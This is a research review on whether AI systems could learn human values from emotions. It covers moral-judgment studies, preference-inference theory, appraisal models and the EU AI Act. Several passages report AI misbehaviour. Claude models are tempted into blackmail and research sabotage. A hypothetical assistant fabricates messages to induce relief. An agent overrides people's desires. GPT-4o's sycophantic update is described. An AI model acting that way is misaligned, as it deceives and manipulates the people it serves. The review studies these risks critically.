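Language models show signs of progress in matching people's views on moral questions such as divorce and euthanasia. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) compared models' judgments with two international surveys. For many older or smaller models, the correlation with survey responses was near zero or negative, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did substantially better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers asked the GPT-4o models for ratings directly but inferred the older models' views from the probabilities they gave to words such as "right" and "wrong".

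Emotions also vary with culture, and models can get them wrong even for a group that their training data covers well. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used a study of 598 people, half of them European American and half Latin American. The European Americans expressed emotions that set a person apart, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, while the Latin Americans did the reverse. The researchers then told six models, several of them small, to answer as European Americans (DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B). The answers from all six favoured the emotions that connect people. Those answers may have reflected the friendly manner of a chatbot instead of the people the models were supposed to represent.

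Models also tend to exaggerate agreement within a group. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, reports that larger models match people's average choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, but make those choices almost every time, even though people are divided. Such a model could predict a majority's values well and still be wrong about the person it is talking to.

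### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also predict a moral verdict correctly but be wrong about why people reach it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b rated the doctor's character and motives on the same six-point scales that people had used. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud. The human ratings come from a sample of 125 people.

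| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Reporting the fraud reflected well on the doctor in both people's and models' answers. But people didn't think it showed a greater wish to help others, and they suspected some hostility. Every model's answers described the doctor as kinder, and none showed as large an increase in hostility as people's did.

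The models' ratings may be fairer to the doctor than people's are, but they are wrong as predictions of how people judge, and this error carries over to new cases. If a nurse asked one of these models how her colleagues would treat her after she reported a fraud, its answer might lead her to expect gratitude and leave her unprepared for their suspicion.

Earlier research also found that models failed to carry knowledge over from one kind of question to another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorsed and their judgements about concrete cases. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but testing them only on principles wouldn't show whether they do.

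### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are a natural comparison for a system that has to learn about an experience it has never had. Studies that Xu and colleagues cite found that people born with little or no sight represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. A person who has never seen red can learn that it is closer to orange than to blue and that it suits a warning sign, and can then use that knowledge to choose a sign's colour. This counts strongly against the claim that nobody can understand a quality without experiencing it, at least if understanding a quality means being able to make predictions about it and apply the concept.

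The comparison between a language model and a person born blind has limits. She still has touch, hearing and sensations from inside her body, and Xu and colleagues note that these overlap with visual knowledge. For example, she can feel the warmth of a fire that others call red. She also has fears and pleasures of her own, so when someone tells her that a colour is alarming, she knows what alarm is like. A language model has to learn about both the colour and the alarm indirectly. Her success therefore doesn't guarantee that a model would succeed, and it would be more surprising if one did.

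Language models also learn far less efficiently than people do. Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Feelings and a body may be a shortcut that lets a child learn from a few scoldings what a model has to learn from billions of sentences. If so, they would be very useful for learning values but not necessary. This would also explain why models do worst on subjects that people seldom write about.

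### Knowledge without concern

People can know what others value without caring about it. An anthropologist may describe a society's food taboos accurately and then eat the forbidden food at home without a qualm. More worryingly, many prisoners with high psychopathy scores can tell which acts other people consider wrong without being much concerned about them. But these prisoners grew up with bodies and at least some feelings, so they don't show that someone could learn what others consider wrong with no feelings at all.

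The studies of language models provide better evidence on that point. Unless today's models have feelings, the results show that a system without feelings can learn a great deal about what people feel and approve of. The evidence on applying this knowledge is more mixed, because models that recognise a feeling can still respond badly to it or misread the motives behind a verdict. These tests provide almost no evidence about whether models are moved by what they know. A model gives up nothing by choosing "relief" for Alfonso, and it could answer equally well whether it was inclined to help him or to cheat him.

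To test a model for concern, researchers must give it some reason to ignore what it knows. Kutasov and colleagues did this by tempting Claude models to blackmail people or sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave in, although it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. Training on examples of ethical reasoning made such behavior much rarer, yet it gave the model no body and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings. So a model can know right from wrong and still act badly, but developers can get it to act on that knowledge more often without giving it feelings.

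Proponents of machines with feelings could reply that only real concern would hold up in situations outside a system's training. They may be right, but no study has compared a system that has feelings with an equally knowledgeable one that lacks them. Until one does, better scores on emotion tests bring both benefits and risks. An assistant that can predict what would frighten Ana is well placed to protect her, but it would be just as useful to her uncle if he were giving it instructions.

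## What learning values from emotion would require

An assistant with information about what frightens most people still has to learn what matters to the person it is helping. If the critics are at least partly right and choices alone can't show this, developers would need a reason to treat emotions as evidence of what someone wants, and a model that connects the two. They would also need usable measurements, a rule for deciding which emotions to take into account, and a way to stop the system from causing the feelings it is meant to learn from.

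### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, comes from applying one to the other:

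π = p(R)

An observer sees only π. Suppose Karim visits his aunt every Sunday and never goes to the dentist. At least four descriptions fit.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does, including bad teeth |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does |
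| Acts the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Plans fairly well, with ordinary biases | Ordinary human wants | He cares about his aunt and his teeth, but fear keeps him from the dentist |

All four predict his actions perfectly. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

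When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct description must contain enough information to reproduce Karim's behaviour. The three absurd ones need only a few more lines, but the sensible one must also specify how strong each bias is. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. They argue well for their conjecture that the sensible description is much longer, but they do not prove it.

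Learning values may still be possible despite this result, but a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no observation of behaviour could establish. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

Inferring preferences is also hard in practice. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, after watching demonstrations of household behaviour, correctly named about 63% of preferences for particular options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. When the demonstrations showed someone washing fruit before cutting it, the model often went straight to cutting.

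### Regret as a normative assumption

Armstrong proposed one such assumption in a forum post, *Normative assumptions: regret*. People often feel regret when things turn out differently from what they wanted, so a learner could assume that regret reveals what they wanted. The learner needs this assumption because expressing regret is itself behaviour, and the proof applies to it as much as to Karim's visits.

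In the post's example, someone is equally likely to receive a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Treated only as behaviour, her words are compatible with her preferring the phone and simply liking to say them. On the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate, she prefers the sword. She could still, absurdly, intend to lie about wanting it and fail because she always does the opposite of what would serve her aims. But if she also keeps trying to get the sword, the simplest remaining explanation is that she wants it and acts sensibly. Simplicity is useful again here because the assumption has already ruled out enough of the alternatives.

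Regret isn't always accurate. Someone may praise a present because the aunt who gave it is in the room. A commenter on the post imagines a person who regrets every choice, so their regret would reveal nothing. Armstrong also warns that relying on regret alone could produce a system that merely minimises it. The system might do this by never offering anyone a choice.

Emotion can also help separate biases from values. In a sequel, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong imagines three reasons why a shopper might offer less for the same product. She may have just heard an irrelevant low number, or the seller may have insulted her, either in private or on a public broadcast. He would call the effect of the number a bias, her response to the public insult perfectly rational, and her response to the private insult something in between. Her pride is at stake in the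 insults, whereas nobody cares about matching prices to random numbers. He admits that people and cultures would draw this line very differently.

So regret and relief don't supply the missing assumption by themselves. Somebody has to decide when they count as evidence. But learning from choices also relies on an unproved assumption, that people tend to choose what they want. Using both choices and emotions helps because they fail in different situations. A frightened man avoids the dentist although he wants healthy teeth, but his regret when he gets toothache is probably a good guide to what he wants.

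### A visit from love or from guilt

Suppose an assistant wants to know whether Karim visits his aunt from love or from guilt, and begins by giving each a probability of 0.5. He would visit with probability 0.9 in either case. Bayes's rule gives the probability of guilt after the assistant sees him go:

P(guilt | visit) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

Karim's visits to his aunt have not helped the assistant tell whether he goes from guilt or from love, and a hundred more would not help either. One Sunday his aunt cancels because she has a cold. Suppose the probability that Karim would feel relieved is 0.6 if he visits from guilt and 0.1 if he visits from love, to allow for the occasional week when he is exhausted.

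| What the assistant observes | Probability under guilt | Probability under love | Resulting probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| He visits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| He is relieved, measured accurately | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| He is not relieved, measured accurately | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| A poor detector reports relief | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

One accurate observation of Karim's relief raises the probability that he visited out of guilt to 0.86, while a report of relief from the poor detector raises it only to 0.57. A detector would produce the lower figure if it reported relief 48% of the time when he was relieved and 28% of the time when he wasn't. If he visited out of love, most of its reports of relief would be false alarms.

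Repeated measurements can make up for some of this. Reports of relief from the poor detector on six occasions would bring the probability of guilt to 0.85, but only if its errors were independent. If it misreads Karim because his face looks relaxed whatever he feels, the later reports add almost nothing to the first.

The calculation also assumes that relief is six times as likely under guilt as under love. Nobody could learn that ratio from records of visits. Developers would have to get it from people who reported both their feelings and their reasons, and those reports could be wrong.

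Even a firm conclusion that Karim visits out of guilt wouldn't show that he should stop. He may feel guilty because he promised his late mother that he would look after her sister, and he may value keeping that promise more than a free Sunday. The conclusion could still help the assistant decide what to offer. If he visits out of love, he might like the assistant to suggest a long phone call when he has to miss a week. If he visits out of guilt, he might prefer help arranging for his cousins to share the visits.

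### Working backwards from emotions to desires

The example treats relief as a simple sign of guilt. Researchers have built more general models based on how people appraise events. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), which tests such reasoning in language models, gives the example that people are likely to feel angry if they think an event is unfair, it obstructs their goals and someone else is responsible. Anger at a queue-jumper therefore suggests that a person wants to be served soon and cares about fairness.

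The most detailed model comes from Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. It covers the last round of the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If one steals, the thief takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model works in three steps:

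1. It infers a player's preferences from the choice to split or steal. These cover money, dislike of ending up with more or less than the other player, and concern about what the audience will think of the player's motives. It also infers what the player expected the opponent to do.
2. It calculates appraisals, such as how good the outcome is given those preferences, how far it differs from what the player expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
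3. It converts the appraisals into predicted strengths for 20 emotions, using weights it learned from the predictions of 554 people.

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model against predictions by another 1,512 people about players presented with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer or a city councilman. Agreement was 0.854 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.762 when the model couldn't use a player's choice to update its estimate of the player's preferences, and to 0.663 when the model included only money. The money-only version largely failed on envy, guilt and gratitude. It also did poorly on joy, because people expected a player who split the pot and took half to be about as happy as one who stole it and took twice as much.

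This model runs from desires to emotions, but learning values requires the opposite direction. In Ong, Zaki and Goodman's *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (2018), a review of this research, such reasoning includes what others call reverse appraisal. It amounts to another use of Bayes's rule:

P(desire | emotion, event) ∝ P(emotion | desire, event) × P(desire)

If a player takes the whole pot and looks guilty, the rule raises the probability that she cares about fairness. Children can reason this way too. In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues tested children with an average age of 5.9 years on cases where a person's actions alone did not reveal her beliefs or desires. The children could infer both from whether her expression became happier, became sadder or stayed the same when she saw the outcome.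 In a later study, *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, adults correctly inferred people's desires in every condition, but their success with beliefs depended on which reactions they saw.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, combine choices and expressions in one model. It represents how much a player cares about others by an angle θ:

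U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other player's payoff

At 0° only the player's own payoff counts, and at 45° both players' payoffs count equally. Suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. A player at 0° prefers to exploit, because exploiting has a utility of 5 and cooperating has a utility of 3. At 45°, cooperating has a utility of about 4.2 and exploiting about 3.5, so the player prefers to cooperate. Joy after cooperation and regret after exploitation are therefore evidence for an angle near 45°.

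The researchers applied the model to data from 711 people who had each played 20 rounds with an expressive partner. One participant had heard that the partner had a bad reputation, so the model's angle started at 0°. By the last round, after generous play and cooperative expressions, it had reached 41°. Across all participants, the inferred angle correlated with people's own ratings of the partner at 0.36, and the predicted chance of cooperation correlated with their expectations at 0.42. These correlations account for only about 13% and 18% of the variation.

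A larger problem for value learning is that these tests compare the models with observers, so a system could match the observers perfectly and share all their mistakes. Houlihan and colleagues state that they are modelling how people think about emotions and didn't test whether those people are right. In the data Terada and colleagues used, the experimenters had scripted the partner's strategy and expressions, so there were no real desires to discover. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models reason about appraisals, also scores them against human observers.

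Tests against people's own reports give a better idea of what is possible. Houlihan and colleagues cite a program that used human ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real events to pick which of 14 emotions each person had reported. It was right 51% of the time, far above chance, but it was given appraisal information that an assistant would usually have to infer.

*PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational agent that infers feelings and their causes. Its estimates correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.68 for valence and 0.54 for how much control they felt they had, and less closely for arousal. Its average error for valence was 1.20, compared with 1.33 for a language model without explicit appraisal and 1.68 for a method based on a list of emotional words. Most of the improvement over the word list therefore came from using context, and a smaller part came from explicit appraisal.

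One participant valued the agent for identifying "what was responsible" for an emotion she couldn't name. The agent may have found the real cause or only suggested a plausible one that she accepted, and we can't tell which from her gratitude.

### Faces, bodies and cultures

How much an observer can learn about emotion from a face depends partly on which theory of emotion is right. *A neurocognitive model of perceptual decision‐making on emotional signals* describes the view that people everywhere are born with the same ways of expressing emotions, so an observer can recognise an emotion with high certainty without other information. On a rival view, the observer has to reconstruct the appraisals behind an expression.

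People often hide their feelings, which is a serious problem for the view that reading faces is enough. In one scene from *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), a man jokes about a reality television show. A woman who despises the show, and expects the others to despise it too, laughs loudly. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B interpreted her laughter as real amusement, but identified her disdain once they were given a record of how she appraised the situation. An assistant watching through a camera would not have that record.

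Human observers aren't a perfect standard either. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* finds that people combine faces with context only to a limited extent, which varies by emotion and observer. It adds that a disproportionate amount of research has used standard facial expressions in isolation, which are poor preparation for interpreting masked laughter.

People can deliberately disguise their emotions, and measuring the body avoids this problem, but bodily reactions are too similar across emotions to identify most of them, as Rolls argues. Brain signals can be useful for narrower purposes. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used rewards decoded from people's neural signals to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around an obstacle. The arm learned about as well as it did with detailed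 handwritten rewards, and much better than it did with infrequent rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), the signal occurs when a person notices the robot making a mistake. That is enough to correct a movement, but it wouldn't reveal whether the person was afraid the robot would break something or annoyed at the delay.

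Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious way of looking inside a person. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and stays in the game with a strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Her action is the same in both cases, but examining the procedure she used would reveal whether she wants to win his money or flatter him. With a real brain, though, researchers would first have to decide which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that labeling requires assumptions too.

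Cultural differences can mislead a system even when its sensors work perfectly. Suppose Karim's family would think it shameful to show relief at a cancelled visit. He might then show relief with probability 0.15 if he visits out of guilt and 0.05 if he visits out of love. If he shows none, the correct probability of guilt is 0.47, barely below the starting value of 0.5. An assistant that still assumed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for showing relief would put guilt at 0.31 and be too confident that he visits out of love.

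Developers could reduce such errors by learning how each person usually expresses feelings and by combining several kinds of evidence. Asking the person is often better still. Karim might explain that he was relieved because he and his aunt had quarrelled the week before, which no measurement of his pulse could show. But he might also lie or not know the answer, so his answers, expressions and choices should all count as evidence, and none should automatically override the others.

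### Which emotions to heed

People also have feelings that they reject or that rest on mistakes, and this problem would become more pressing if feelings could be measured accurately. Karim's assistant might detect any of the following.

| What Karim feels | Why the assistant shouldn't simply act on it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt about missing a visit | He wrongly believes that nobody else visits his aunt | Tell him that his cousin goes on Wednesdays |
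| Embarrassment at being seen with her wheelchair | He is ashamed of this feeling and wants to overcome it | Continue to suggest outings |
| Relief when she cancels | It may reflect one tiring week | Wait, or ask him about it |
| A strong urge to call a gambling line after each visit | He wants to call but doesn't enjoy it | Ask whether he would like help in stopping |

Karim's guilt is easiest to deal with, because it depends on a false belief that the assistant can correct. His embarrassment is harder, since he could know all the facts and still feel it. D'Arms and Jacobson would ask whether the embarrassment is fitting. If the assistant can't tell, it could ask whether Karim endorses the feeling, as defenders of ideal preferences would.

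Armstrong later proposed a general procedure for such conflicts. As *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises it, the system collects many partial preferences, each with its context, and sorts them by level. Karim's wish to avoid being seen with the wheelchair is on the lowest level, and his wish not to be governed by embarrassment is on a higher one because it is about the first wish. The system works from the top level down, adjusting its procedure after each level, until it has a single utility function. Karim's higher-level wish would therefore affect how much his embarrassment counts.

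This seems right for Karim, but a higher level isn't always wiser. A man whose family taught him that men don't cry may disapprove of his grief, even though it shows what he loved. His disapproval mainly reflects his upbringing. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people assess their values differently depending on the order of the questions. A system that prioritized reflection would therefore need to check that someone's reflective view was stable, preferably by asking on different days and in different words.

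Under a more cautious rule, when a person's feeling conflicts with their choice or stated principle, the assistant would point out the conflict and leave the decision to them. This wouldn't work in emergencies or for someone too ill to answer, and an assistant that asked about every mood would be very annoying. But the rule suits important decisions that can wait, such as whether to move an elderly aunt into a care home.

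A feeling that the assistant shouldn't act on can still be worth recording. If Karim's embarrassment makes him likely to cancel an outing at the last minute, the assistant needs to know this to plan well, even though it shouldn't help him hide his aunt.

### When good feelings become the goal

The most dangerous mistake would be to reward a system for producing the feelings it uses as evidence. Suppose an assistant earns reward whenever Karim feels relieved. It could send him a false message that his aunt has cancelled, or tell him that she no longer notices who visits, which would end his guilt whether or not it was true. His relief would be real in both cases, but it would no longer be good evidence of what he values.

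Models that predict emotions are easy to use in this way. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, took the model of the game show and, without retraining it to plan, used it to choose events that would make a player feel a given emotion. It simulates each possible intervention I and favours those with the highest predicted strength of the target emotion e:

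P(I) ∝ exp(β × E[e | I])

In one experiment, 300 people saw the result of a game and could change one of the two players' decisions, or leave both as they were, to make a player feel more of an emotion such as envy. The model's probabilities correlated with their choices at 0.86, compared with 0.46 for a version that considered only money. When another 250 people designed whole games, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.16.

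The study shows that the model plans much as people do, but it doesn't show that those plans would succeed. Chen and colleagues introduce the model with the example of cheering up a child whose favourite toy has broken. But the formula works equally well with guilt as the target, and a charity's fundraising system could use it to find the message that makes Karim feel guiltiest about not giving.

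Uncertainty about what people want doesn't necessarily protect them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can override someone's desires, for instance through propaganda or drugs. Suppose that leaving Karim alone is worth 10 by his present desires. The agent could instead make him crave something very easy to supply. This would be worth 200 if the new craving counts as what he really wants, and 9 if his old desires are still the right standard. Even if the agent gives the craving only a 1% chance of counting, overriding him has the higher expected value:

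0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91

A system could also override someone while pursuing the right values. If Karim often fails to do what he wants, an agent that took control of him might satisfy his desires better than he would. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which explain why most people would object to this.

A milder version of the same problem, flattery, has already occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, and the company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users gave those ratings deliberately. A system that learned from faces or heartbeats would get feedback much more often, and people would have less control over what they rewarded.

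Developers can reduce the danger by using feelings as evidence without making them the goal. The assistant would use Karim's relief to update its estimate of what he values, and would earn reward for serving those values. An assistant that could influence the estimate would still have a reason to make him easy to please, so it should give most weight to feelings it did nothing to cause, such as his reaction when his aunt herself cancels.

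Developers could also test whether a good feeling would last once the person learned what caused it. Karim's relief would turn into anger if he learned that the assistant had invented the cancellation, but his comfort from a true message that his cousin was visiting would last. The test is better at detecting deception than gradual changes in what a person wants. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered for years may know it and no longer mind, so developers would need to compare what he says now with what he wanted before the flattery began.

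### The European ban at work and in schools

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. An employer therefore can't use webcams to find out which tasks its staff enjoy, even to give them more of those tasks. Employees and pupils can't easily refuse such monitoring, and mistakes would be common because faces are poor evidence of emotion.

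The ban remains in force after the EU revised the Act in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026) says the revisions keep the law's main provisions. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the revisions delay some requirements, simplify smaller organisations' duties and extend restrictions on harmful uses, including sexual deepfakes made without consent.

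Outside workplaces and schools, the Act permits emotion recognition in many cases, but treats it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people they use it on. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This prohibition would cover some of the worst ways of making people feel good, but probably not ordinary flattery.

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats, and the European Commission's guidelines apply this definition to the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an office assistant that infers frustration from what an employee types. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so an employer may monitor whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. Developers who want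 to learn values from emotion at work in the EU will mostly have to rely on what people choose to write, which can include the reasons for their reactions that a camera can't record, but will leave out reactions they don't notice or mention.
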